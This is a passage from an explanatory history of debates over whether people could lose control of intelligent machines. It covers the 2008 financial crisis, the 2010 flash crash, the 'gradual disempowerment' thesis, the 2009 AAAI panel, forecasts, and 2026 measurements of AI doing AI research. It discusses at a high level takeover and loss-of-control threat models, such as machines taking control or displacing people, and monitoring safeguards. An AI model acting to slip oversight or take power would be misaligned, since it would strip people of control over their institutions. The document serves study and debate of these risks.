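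2. *Complexity.* With machines deciding, the system grows more complicated than people could have managed by themselves.
3. *Inability to judge.* People lose practice while the decisions get harder, until they cannot tell a good decision from a bad one.
4. *Inability to switch off.* So much depends on the system that stopping it would do more harm than leaving it on.

Suppose a program runs a city's food deliveries and scores 100 on a measure of how well people eat, while human dispatchers would score 90. At first, the city will go back to the dispatchers if the program's score drops below 90. Ten years later, the dispatchers have retired, the shops keep only a day's stock, and going back to manual work would score 20. The city now has to accept any score above 20, even though the program is no more intelligent than before and has no ambitions.

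People also depend on many things they control. A city would be in serious trouble without its waterworks, but its engineers can test the water and mend the pumps. So the third step matters most, and people can do something about it. The city could pay a few dispatchers to stay in practice. But this costs money every year, and a private delivery company that pays for such practice may lose customers to one that doesn't.

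### Replies to Dooling

Hibbard's letter on the financial crisis was the first of six that the Times printed on 19 October. In March, before Dooling's op-ed, he had submitted an op-ed of his own on the need for regulation to prevent future financial crises. He also proposed regulation as the remedy for dangerous machines.

The journalist Thomas Edsall put Dooling's question to specialists in computing, finance and economics for *Man Versus Machine*, which appeared on 1 November. Most of them blamed people. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, pointed out that millions of Americans had bid up the price of houses in a market with "no computers in it". Kurzweil blamed borrowing. He said Wall Street firms were leveraged 30 to 1. At that ratio, a fall of about 3 per cent in the value of their assets would make them insolvent. The computers had reported this accurately,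 he said, while "humans were asleep at the switch". George Dyson, a historian of technology whose essay Dooling had cited in support, wanted more computers in banking, because human beings had "robbed the banks".

Cassio Pennachin, an AI entrepreneur, said many rating agencies had wrongly assumed that one borrower's default made another's no more likely. For example, five loans might each have a 5 per cent chance of default. If the defaults are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.05 to the fifth power, or about one in three million. If a fall in house prices would make all five default together, the chance is one in 20. This mistake has little to do with superhuman complexity, because anyone who understands the assumption can question it. Ben Goertzel explained that people often didn't because a risk assessor with no good method must either use a doubtful one or admit to having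 none, and naturally chooses the doubtful method.

The reply closest to Dooling's view came from Tom Edsall, a chief technology officer at Cisco and no known relation of the journalist. He thought that bad regulation had caused the crisis and that computers had made it bigger and faster. Each program, in his view, did what its creator wanted, but nobody understood how the programs affected one another. "Certainly there is no one in control," he said. His claim is more plausible than Dooling's, because a system can be out of control without machines being in charge of it.

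### Lanier on giving in to software

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) equated machine autonomy with people abdicating responsibility. He argued that "we make ourselves stupid in order to make the computer software seem smart", and gave an example close to Dooling's subject. Americans borrowed money they did not need, he wrote, because the simple programs that set their credit ratings rewarded it.

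Lanier meant this as a reason not to believe in AI, but it also describes how people can start to depend on a bad program. Knowing that the program is crude does little to help a borrower, who may pay more for a mortgage if he refuses to adapt to it. The lenders could stop using it, as Lanier would say, but a lender that stops alone has to find another way to judge millions of strangers.

Lanier returned to the subject in a Times op-ed on 9 August 2010. Pimple (2010), in a blog post also titled *The First Church of Robotics*, quotes his worry that people who treat computers as persons also come to see persons as computers. Lanier's example was the machine IBM was preparing for the quiz show *Jeopardy!* He argued that the public would have learned more about how to use it if IBM had called it a new kind of search engine. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *Jaron Lanier* (2010), he also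 objected to the writer Clay Shirky's idea that people who forward tweets take part in a global brain's thinking.

Lanier has a point about names, because people are more likely to check the results of a search engine than the advice of something they regard as a mind. Pimple agreed with much of this, but thought AI research could clarify human nature as well as mystify it. Neither considered cases where people know exactly what a machine is and still cannot check its answers.

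### What the inquiry into the 2008 crisis blamed

The Democratic majority of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) called the financial crisis avoidable and blamed failures of regulation and corporate governance, among other causes. It rejected "computer models gone haywire" as an explanation. It said that the Federal Reserve could have set prudent mortgage standards but did not, and that firms traded mortgage securities they had never examined. The Republican members issued two dissenting reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial crisis panel finds many at fault*.

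But the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also found that banks and rating agencies had relied on mathematical models to predict risk, "replacing judgment in too many instances". The head of Citigroup said that a very large holding of highly rated mortgage securities would not have attracted his attention. This was delegation, and it weakened people's judgement. Most of these people could have looked more closely, but they did not want to because they were making so much money.

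Secrecy caused much of the remaining confusion. Firms made derivative contracts privately, so outsiders could not see who owed what to whom. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what risks Lehman's derivatives had created. A disclosure rule would have helped with that, but it would not solve the problem of decisions that no human could follow.

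The last step of the argument fits 2008 best. In the Commission's account, the government had to choose between risking the collapse of the whole financial system and putting in trillions of dollars. It could not let the system stop, but people ran the banks it depended on. The crisis is therefore good evidence that a society can become unable to switch off something it has built, but poor evidence that computers were in charge. Dooling was also complaining about people when he wrote in *Rise of the Machines*, a later note on his op-ed, that nobody had been prosecuted.

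### The crash of 6 May 2010

Computers played a much more direct part in the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. The main US share indices were already down more than 4 per cent that afternoon when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the summary of the official inquiry by the staffs of two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

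The inquiry traced the crash to one large sale. A trader wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the trader gave the job to a program that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program finished within 20 minutes. The same trader had earlier needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using both manual selling and programs that took account of price.

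High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. The report called this a "hot-potato" effect (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). The reselling raised the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. Under the 9 per cent rule, a minute with 10,000 trades leads to 900 sales in the next, and a minute with 50,000 leads to 4,500, even if the extra 40,000 trades are the same contracts being resold. The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon afterwards.

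The crash was the kind of failure Tom Edsall had described in 2008. The selling program did what its user had asked, and the harm came from its interaction with other programs. Nobody could have worked out the cause in four and a half minutes, but investigators did so in less than five months, and a pause of a few seconds was enough to halt the slide. The crash therefore supports the third step only in a limited form, that people cannot judge decisions *in time*. It counts against the fourth, because switching the market off briefly did no lasting harm. However, the safeguard that paused the market was automatic, since a person would probably have been too slow.

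### Gradual disempowerment

Kaczynski worried that people would come to depend on machines, whereas Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry more that society will stop depending on people. Workers have received about 60 per cent of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of that output. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, so these institutions have to serve people at least fairly well. People can also vote, strike or boycott, though a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers.

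If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that protection weakens. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. People stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes the machines harder to replace. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies that pay those taxes can use their money to influence policy. None of this requires a sudden jump in what AI can do, or machines that conspire to take power.

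Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may become richer while losing influence. For example, if an economy grew 20-fold while the share going to workers fell from 60 to 6 per cent, workers' total income would double, but they would have a tenth of their former share of the spending that guides what companies produce. In *absolute disempowerment*, people cannot afford necessities, because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. The roboticist Hans Moravec had described this outcome in a book that Joy quoted in 2000. Moravec thought governments could tax the robots' output and keep people "in high style", perhaps for a long while, but that works only as long as people still control the government.

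The weakest part of the argument is the step from being unnecessary to being powerless. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the protection people get from being needed is hard to recognise because it has never been absent, but this also means that nobody has seen what happens without it. The nearest cases are probably countries whose governments rely largely on oil revenue. Saudi Arabia's rulers give their citizens generous benefits and very little say in government. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the economic need for them, although even Norway still needs its people to work.

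*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the theory for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Progress could be interrupted because AI developers need electricity, chips and investors who expect customers. Mass unemployment could drive away the customers, or lead voters to elect a government that stops the process while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to prevent this by influencing politics and public opinion. They may be right, but this explains why resistance would be difficult without showing that it would fail.

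Researchers also disagree about the remedy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recommends managing how AI enters society and ensuring that people's needs are met. A guaranteed income would do a lot to prevent absolute disempowerment, but its recipients could still have no influence over who pays it or whether it continues. Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough either, and they say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan. They doubt that even the owners would stay in control, because AI systems would do too much work, too quickly, for people to oversee. Owners could use other machines to check that work, as the exchange did in 2010, but they would then have to know whether those machines were reliable.

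## The sceptical view of AI researchers

Most of the people who warned about superintelligent machines worked outside mainstream AI research. A group of leading researchers considered the warnings in 2008 and 2009 and were mostly unconvinced. Selman, who co-chaired the group, later recalled that its members found the warnings "too alarmist" and thought that developments in the field needed careful study but no urgent action.

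### The panel and the Asilomar meeting

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of AAAI, convened the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008. He told The New York Times that AAAI would have had to make a statement sooner or later, "given the rising voice of the technorati". Under the terms of reference, which AAAI published on its page about the study by Horvitz and Selman, the panel would consider whether machines might match or surpass people, respond to fears about losing control of them, and reflect on guidelines for research and policies to constrain autonomous systems.

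The panel had 25 members, including its two chairs. The other 23 were Alan Mackworth, Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz, Craig Boutilier, David McAllester, David Parkes, David Waltz, Diana Spears, Edwina Rissland, Greg Cooper, Manuela Veloso, Margaret Boden, Michael Wellman, Milind Tambe, Oren Etzioni, Peter Stone, Sarit Kraus, Sebastian Thrun, Sheila McIlraith, Tom Dean, Tom Dietterich, Tom Mitchell and Toru Ishida.

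Vinge, Omohundro and Yudkowsky, who had argued in print that machines might take control, were not on the panel. In *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Wallach and Allen (2009) found it interesting that nobody from the machine ethics community had attended. Their own book on how machines might make moral decisions had come out that year. The panel therefore knew well what AI programs could do, but it did not include the people most likely to dispute its conclusions.

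The members divided into three subgroups:

- McAllester chaired the one on pace, concerns, control and guidelines, which dealt with the long-term fears.
- Tambe chaired the one on potentially disruptive advances, and on when they might come.
- Waltz chaired the one on ethical and legal challenges.

After several months of calls and emails, the researchers met at Asilomar. AAAI's group photograph shows 19 of them and is dated 21–22 February 2009, a weekend. The New York Times gave the date as 25 February, but that was a Wednesday, and Campbell (2009) described a weekend of debate in the New Scientist article *Smart machines*.

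Horvitz and Selman wrote that they had picked Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", but the choice recalled a famous meeting there in 1975, when biologists discussed the risks of moving genes between organisms. The biologists had already halted some experiments, and their meeting led to guidelines that let the work continue. Horvitz and Selman liked the comparison as an example of scientists taking responsibility, but they thought the similarity ended there, because the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress".

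### What the panel concluded

In the interim report of August 2009, Horvitz and Selman described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". Members expected AI to bring great benefits in medicine, transport, education and science. They thought that the public, novelists and futurists focused on utopia or catastrophe and overlooked the more ordinary opportunities and problems of using AI.

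The panel nevertheless wanted more research on several subjects:

- *Verification.* Researchers should find ways to understand and check the full range of things a complex system might do, so that fewer of them come as a surprise.
- *Explanation.* Machines should be better at explaining their reasoning, their goals and how uncertain they are.
- *Shared control.* People and machines should be able to pass control back and forth smoothly.
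- *Malicious use.* Criminals or hostile governments might build software that studies a person for a long time and then does something costly in secret. The panel knew of no such attack, but wanted work on defences to start before there was one.
- *Privacy.* AI methods could help to protect personal information as well as exploit it.
- *Law and psychology.* Lawyers would have to decide who pays when an autonomous system does unforeseen damage, and psychologists could study how people respond to machines that only appear to care about them.

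One difficulty with shared control is that a person needs time to take over from a machine. If a car driving itself at 30 metres a second hands control to a passenger who needs five seconds to take in the situation, it travels 150 metres before anyone is really driving. A machine that can explain what it has detected and where it is uncertain might shorten that delay, which is one reason the panel's requests for explanation and for shared control are connected.

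This list is surprisingly useful to someone who fears a loss of control. Omohundro's chess robot would be much less dangerous if its owner could verify in advance what it might do, or if it truthfully explained its goals. The panel and the people it called radical disagreed about how likely disaster was, but they could have agreed on much of the research.

The interim report gives no dates for any advance, although timing was part of the panel's task. In July, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), IJCAI's notice for the panel's public session, still listed one subgroup's subject as "the nature and timing of disruptive advances". By August, the chairs were calling it the subgroup on shorter-term challenges. The only dates come from Campbell's account of the July session. Members all agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle, but their estimates of when it might arrive ranged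 from 20 to 1,000 years.

### Markoff's article and the interim report

Markoff's July article came out some days before the interim report, so he had to rely on interviews and members' public statements. The article and the report give very different impressions.

| Subject | Markoff's article | Interim report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mood of the researchers | "Impressed and alarmed" | "Deep enthusiasm and optimism" |
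| Limits on research | The scientists are debating them | No proposal for any |
| Superintelligence | They generally discount a highly centralised kind | Overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion |
| Lost jobs | A legitimate concern | No mention |
| Criminal use of AI | A particular focus of the meeting | Research should begin before the first attack |
| Weapons | Robots that kill autonomously exist or soon will | Targeting decisions raise legal and ethical questions |

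They agree on superintelligence. The post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009), written the same day, took the article to mean that the panel was looking at near-term issues.

Markoff's claim about limits on research has some support too. The panel's terms of reference covered guidelines for research, and Horvitz told him that the panel was looking for ways to steer research away from catastrophe. Markoff added that some of the work might take place in a high-security laboratory. But the panel could have discussed limits without wanting any, and its recommendations included none.

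The word "alarmed" has the weakest support. Markoff's closest example of an alarmed member was Mitchell, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who had arrived very optimistic and thought Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. Mitchell said the meeting had made him want to be more outspoken, particularly about "the vast amounts of data collected about our personal lives". He left more worried than he came, but about privacy. Horvitz compared the excitement about the singularity to belief in the Rapture.

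The interim report does not mention jobs, but it is a short summary, so the omission is not good evidence that the members were unconcerned about them. Markoff may well have reported something the chairs left out.

Later coverage moved further from both texts. Eight days after Markoff's article, Oneindia's *Scientists secretly fear AI robot-machines may soon outsmart men* (2009) said that scientists were "secretly panicking".

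### Why the members were sceptical

The interim report gives the panel's conclusions but very little of its reasoning, so most of that has to come from members' comments to reporters.

Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists openly called the pace of the field's progress "somewhat disappointing". Dietterich, of Oregon State University, told the July session that much AI research aimed at "idiot-savants", programs that are good at one narrow task. According to Campbell, most members accepted that an intelligence explosion was possible in theory but did not expect one in the foreseeable future, because no existing project looked likely to produce a machine that could improve itself.

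This forecast was reasonable for the next few years but much less informative about the next few decades, because a project that matters in 2030 would not have existed yet.

Some members also thought the terms were too vague, and recommended research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds. They were right, since Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed over whether the term meant an explosion that took a week or could include one that took two years. A person could consistently think a one-week explosion absurd and a two-year one quite likely.

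Finally, members thought there were more immediate problems. "Perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries," Dietterich said. His colleagues described a smartphone virus that would silently follow the owner's messages, voice, diary and bank details, and then impersonate the owner with little help from the thieves who had planted it. Most of the researchers thought they could develop such a virus themselves. "If we could do it, they could," Mitchell said, referring to organised crime.

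The smartphone virus deserved attention, but this justified neglecting superintelligence only if work on one took attention from the other. Sometimes it did, since researchers have limited hours and newspapers limited space. But Horvitz also warned that people were close to building systems so complex and opaque that nobody understood them, and better methods for understanding them would help with both problems.

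### The engineers' magazine

The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special issue on the singularity in June 2008, two months before Tierney's column, and its contributors did not all agree. The contents list, reprinted by the website Nanowerk, includes Hanson on cheap machines putting people out of work and a reply to the sceptics by Vinge. The physicist Richard Jones, by contrast, argued that tiny robots able to repair every fault in the body would violate the laws of physics.

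In *Waiting for the Rapture*, the IEEE Spectrum editor Glenn Zorpette scornfully attacked the idea that people alive in 2008 could escape death by copying their minds into computers. He noticed that believers predicted this "in a period so conveniently short" that they might live to benefit. He argued that they wanted a conscious machine within 25 years because one that arrived in 400 would be no use to someone afraid of dying.

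This is a good reason to distrust a forecast by someone who hopes to live for ever. It doesn't apply to Vinge or Yudkowsky, who thought the same event might kill them, and it doesn't show that the hopeful forecasts are wrong. Despite his tone, Zorpette called the brain "a very powerful and very odd computer" and conceded that engineers would be able to recreate all its functions, including consciousness, given enough time. He mainly disputed the timetable and the prospect of immortality, neither of which settles who would control a superintelligent machine.

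*Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008) made the most careful sceptical argument in the issue. Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, denied that technology was speeding up at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and an 80 per cent fall in child mortality in industrialised countries. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less change, apart from computers and reproductive technology.

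Even if technology had accelerated, he argued, extending the curve into the future would prove nothing. His example was devices that let people send signals from the brain to a computer. They transmitted 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts concluded that the devices would be as fast as speech by 2020.

Those two figures fit almost any prediction equally well. If the rate rises by the same amount each year, it reaches 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters. If it multiplies by the same factor each year, it reaches about 1.4 million bits, far faster than anybody can talk. Nordmann added that sending each bit took great concentration, and that making it effortless would require knowing much more about how particular thoughts correspond to events in the brain.

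This is a strong reply to Kurzweil, who relied heavily on such curves, but a weaker one to Good. Good's argument requires only one machine that is better than people at designing machines, whether or not technology in general has accelerated. A reader called TomC similarly wrote in a comment below Nordmann's article that a history of accelerating technology was "only supporting evidence".

Nordmann also tried to explain why scientists didn't challenge such predictions. Large projects combine many fields, so engineers and physiologists, for example, have to trust each other's claims. Nobody has much incentive to challenge a colleague whose exciting promises help fund everyone. He wanted societies to spend their time on problems technology was already causing.

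### A low likelihood with no published argument

Nordmann's worry about trust also applies to the AAAI panel. Horvitz and Selman recommended telling people outside the field about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists". But they did not explain that rationale in the interim report, so readers could not check it and had to rely on the panel's reputation.

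Parts of the report are also hard to reconcile. The chairs wrote that technical work would improve understanding of how likely an intelligence explosion was, and some members thought that researchers still had to define the term. If so, the panel was in a poor position to call one unlikely. It could have made the weaker claim that it had seen no convincing case for one, which would have been easier to defend.

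The wide range of estimates makes this worse. Suppose five of the 25 members expected human-level AI in 20 years, the rest expected it to take centuries, and each was equally likely to be right. There would then be a 20 per cent chance that people had only 20 years to prepare. "Overall skepticism" would describe the panel accurately, but that chance is too high to ignore.

At least one member, McAllester, was far from sceptical, and he chaired the subgroup that examined the radical outcomes. *The Singularity*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports two milestones that he described. First, people would be able to converse easily with computers, and would notice this when automated help systems became helpful. The second milestone was an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer makes a better version of itself and the process repeats. McAllester was certain that machines would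 be able to do everything that people can, but thought they would need the second step to get there. *The Singularity* disagrees, on the grounds that people can think in ways that no computer ever will. The interim report does not indicate that McAllester held these views.

### Hibbard's reply

In his August 2010 article, Hibbard quoted the panel's recommendation about outreach and grouped the panel with Kurzweil and Lanier as "calming voices". He argued that machines much more intelligent than people would probably exist within the lifetimes of children already born, and that society had to deal with the threats such machines posed. He wanted a public debate about them that was not based on film plots or reassurance.

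Hibbard's sharpest warning was that scepticism serves the future poorly if it "stops us from preparing". He aimed it at Lanier, who had denied that algorithms represent meaning. The warning would be unfair if applied to the panel, which asked for preparation against criminals and hostile governments. Hibbard also accepted the panel's main conclusion, since he wrote that people might not have to fear losing control of the machines.

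He was more worried about obedient machines, which might serve dictators as robot armies but might also belong to ordinary, lawful owners. The panel worried about data thieves and malevolent governments. The interim report doesn't mention a rich family buying a better mind for its children or an employer replacing its staff, both of which are legal and involve no malice. Hibbard's objection is a good one here, because a reader whom the panel had reassured about runaway machines could easily conclude that nothing else about the long term needed attention.

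His argument about timing is weaker. He reasoned that minds have a physical basis and that technology can eventually do anything physically possible. This supports the possibility of human-level AI, which the panel had unanimously accepted, but it does not support his claim that children already born would live to see it.

### After the interim report

The panel does not seem to have issued a final report setting out the rationale it wanted to share. Markoff expected the report by the end of 2009. That December, Bend Bulletin's *Haywire robots no longer just plot devices* (2009) gave the expected date as the next year. In 2026, AAAI's page on the panel still listed only the chairs' interim report, the slides from the July session and Markoff's article.

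Horvitz continued the panel's work through a project meant to follow the effects of AI for a century. He traced the project back to the panel in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. Another panel member chaired its standing committee. In slides also titled *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz said the project was motivated by the difficulty of anticipating what AI will make possible or what problems it will raise. This position is more cautious than the interim report's confidence about radical outcomes, although planning such a long study still suggests more patience than alarm.

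Selman changed his assessment more clearly. About five years after the panel, he wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be "accelerating dramatically". He attributed the acceleration to better machine perception, data from very large numbers of people, and investment by companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu on a scale new to the field.

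He also pointed to neural networks. Their core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman admitted that researchers had not predicted this success, and that many had moved away from neural networks before it came. This counts heavily against the panel's confidence, because its members had judged the future partly by how slowly their own methods were improving.

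Selman still saw no consensus about what to do. Biologists in 1975 could reduce risks by containing their experiments, but he thought it would be much harder to restrict existing techniques such as face recognition, or the autonomous systems that driverless cars need. He thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones. He saw more promise in building safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor a system as it runs. The 2009 panel had wanted research on verification, though it doubted that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. Selman now recommended similar research because more of his colleagues thought human-level AI was approaching.

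AAAI returned to the subject in March 2025 with a report on the future of AI research, led by its outgoing president, Francesca Rossi. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) describes a series of video discussions of selected chapters, the first on developing artificial general intelligence.

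## How soon and how fast: forecasts and the record

Members of the AAAI panel had estimated that human-level AI was anywhere from 20 to 1,000 years away, and much of the disagreement over partners and masters stemmed from that range. People who thought superintelligence was centuries away, or expected it to develop gradually, could leave institutions to adapt as problems appeared, but those who expected it to develop quickly and within decades could not rely on that. Speed matters separately from date, because a machine that arrived in 2100 and took over within a week would leave less time to react after it arrived than one that arrived in 2030 and needed twenty years.

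### The dated forecasts

In 1965 Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge quoted this forecast in his 1993 essay, which gave his own window of 2005 to 2030. He named years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a forecast of "within thirty years" has no fixed end date if people keep repeating it.

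He based the window on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years (between 2002 and 2032). A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than the majority assumed, in which case the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of the brain.

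Vinge also wrote that if he was wrong, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and the world would have very powerful machines that never "wake up". If he was right, machines would take over increasingly high-level jobs until there was true technological unemployment.

Computing power kept growing after the clock speeds of single processors stalled in the mid-2000s, as engineers put more processors to work at once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The predicted unemployment has not arrived. The paper also cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years.

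Kurzweil gave more exact dates than Vinge. He expected machines to reach the human level by 2029, and chose 2045 for the singularity because he thought the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, referred to "the singularity which has already begun" in *Import AI 482*, a late 2026 issue of his newsletter. He had made the case at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October, quoting Vinge. But Clark defines the singularity as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. Vinge considered something very similar in 1993 and did not count it as the singularity. He wrote that without superhuman intelligence, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Vinge's forecast may already be correct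 by Clark's definition, but his own definition requires superhuman intelligence, which he expected by 2030.

### What the surveys found

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists four surveys that began and ended between 2006 and 2011.

| Survey | People | What the machine must do | Typical answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | Unknown | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% said more than 50 years, 41% said never |
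| Bruce Klein's online survey, 2007 | 888 | Surpass human-level intelligence | Median between 2030 and 2050 |
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 21 | Pass the Turing test by conversing like a person | Even chance by 2040 (median) |
| Future of Humanity Institute conference, January 2011 | 35 | Replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | Even chance by 2050 (median) |

The answers varied with who was asked and what they were asked. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports doubts about the gloomiest result, since many of the respondents were probably students and some may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI*, questioned 21 people at a conference about building general AI, a group unlikely to include many who thought the project hopeless. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, warned that their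 respondents were self-selected too. Their respondents' median estimates gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028 and a 90 per cent chance by 2150. They were not very sure about the near future either. A month before IBM's Watson beat the human champions at *Jeopardy!*, their median estimate of its chance of winning was 64.5 per cent.

Some of the answers from 2009 now look wrong. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the respondents thought that funding of $100 billion a year would change their predicted dates by only a few years. Several told Goertzel and his colleagues that this much money might slow the field down, because scholars would focus on money and administration. The largest technology companies now spend several times that much each year, mostly on data centres, and the computing power this buys has driven much of the progress since.

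The same group gave even odds that a machine would be as capable as a third-grade pupil by 2030. Chatbots could do most of a third-grader's schoolwork well before then. One respondent had guessed that this might happen through advances in language processing, "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child".

Hanson instead asked experts about past progress. From about 2012 he asked roughly ten of them how far their own subfields had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years, and about half said between 5 and 10 per cent. At 10 per cent every 20 years, getting all the way to human level takes 200 years. Experts know more about their field's past than its future, so this seemed a sensible way to avoid wishful thinking, but it works only if the pace stays the same.

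### How far AI has come since

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. A model that completes nearly all the ten-minute tasks, half the two-hour ones and hardly any that take a day has a "time horizon" of two hours.

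In METR's January 2026 table, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It doubled almost six times in 29 months, or about once every five months. METR later estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model with a reliable 16-hour horizon would still fail half the tasks of that length, and most jobs have fewer tasks with clear instructions and a definite score than METR's tests do, so the measurement would not show that the model could stand in for an employee for two days.

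A second measure is FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of hard problems that professional mathematicians selected. When it launched in November 2024, the best systems solved 2 per cent of them. By October 2026 they solved 94 per cent, according to Clark. Epoch AI, which runs the test, found errors in 42 per cent of the problems and published a corrected version in June 2026. In September it declared the hardest tier saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the top to rank the best systems.

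The FrontierMath results would have impressed at least one respondent to the 2011 survey, who listed "AI mathematicians as good as the best human mathematicians" among the milestones that would indicate human-level AI was within five years. The results don't quite meet that milestone, because good mathematicians also choose which problems are worth solving.

Clark's most striking example is from physics. Experts wrote 50 unpublished problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored in the high eighties. Its responses maintained that some of the official answers were wrong. When the experts checked, several of them found subtle errors in their own calculations, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

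But AI systems remain weak at some easier tasks. Realtime-Bench tests them on games and web tasks in which the clock keeps running, such as buying a ticket before it sells out. Astra had the best pass rate, 36 per cent. With the clock paused, models that reason at length get closer to 70 or 80 per cent. Vinge imagined a confined machine that easily outpaced its keepers, but in 2026 even the best system often thinks too slowly to finish these tasks in time.

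### AI that works on AI

None of these tests directly measures how well a machine can design better machines, which is the ability Good's argument depends on. Most of the figures on that ability come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes people writing code by hand in 2021, then copying snippets from chatbots, then using agents that could write whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview of the company's coding agent, and that each person produces eight times as much code.

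The amount of code written is a poor measure of research, because someone can write eight times as much without learning anything more. Anthropic measured something more relevant, judgement, by comparing Claude's decisions with those of human researchers at choice points in AI research. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That figure is hard to interpret without the starting share, since a rise from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent would be a 100-fold increase.

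Results from outside tests are more mixed. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that human contributors put in about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each further 1 per cent gain in speed. It then let six AI models try to improve on a highly optimised version, with budgets of up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder.

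In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such an agent to a robot that can pick only the low apples. The robot is very useful in a fresh orchard but much less useful where people have already picked the easy fruit. In the speedrun, people had already found the easy improvements.

The range of what AI can do may be growing, however. FrontierML gives agents money to spend on computing and data for 21 machine-learning tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 improved its average score by 45.4 points with $10 a task and 58.8 points with $200, while a human researcher improved by 56 and 66.1 points. The human did better on equal budgets, but Claude with $200 did better than the human with $10. Clark also describes a start-up, Mirendil, where a single researcher working with AI tools trained a respectable language model in three and a half months for under $10 million. Mirendil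 doesn't think AI can improve itself fully autonomously yet.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI contributes enough to AI research to keep progress accelerating without growth in researchers, chips or other outside inputs. They point out that each discovery can make the next one harder to find, so an intelligence explosion need not follow once machines can design better machines, although Good wrote that it "unquestionably" would. Hanson had asked why returns would not shrink in this way, and they have shrunk in industries from farming to semiconductors. But in AI research the product also helps to do the research, a feedback loop that Yudkowsky emphasised.

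The calculation multiplies three numbers:

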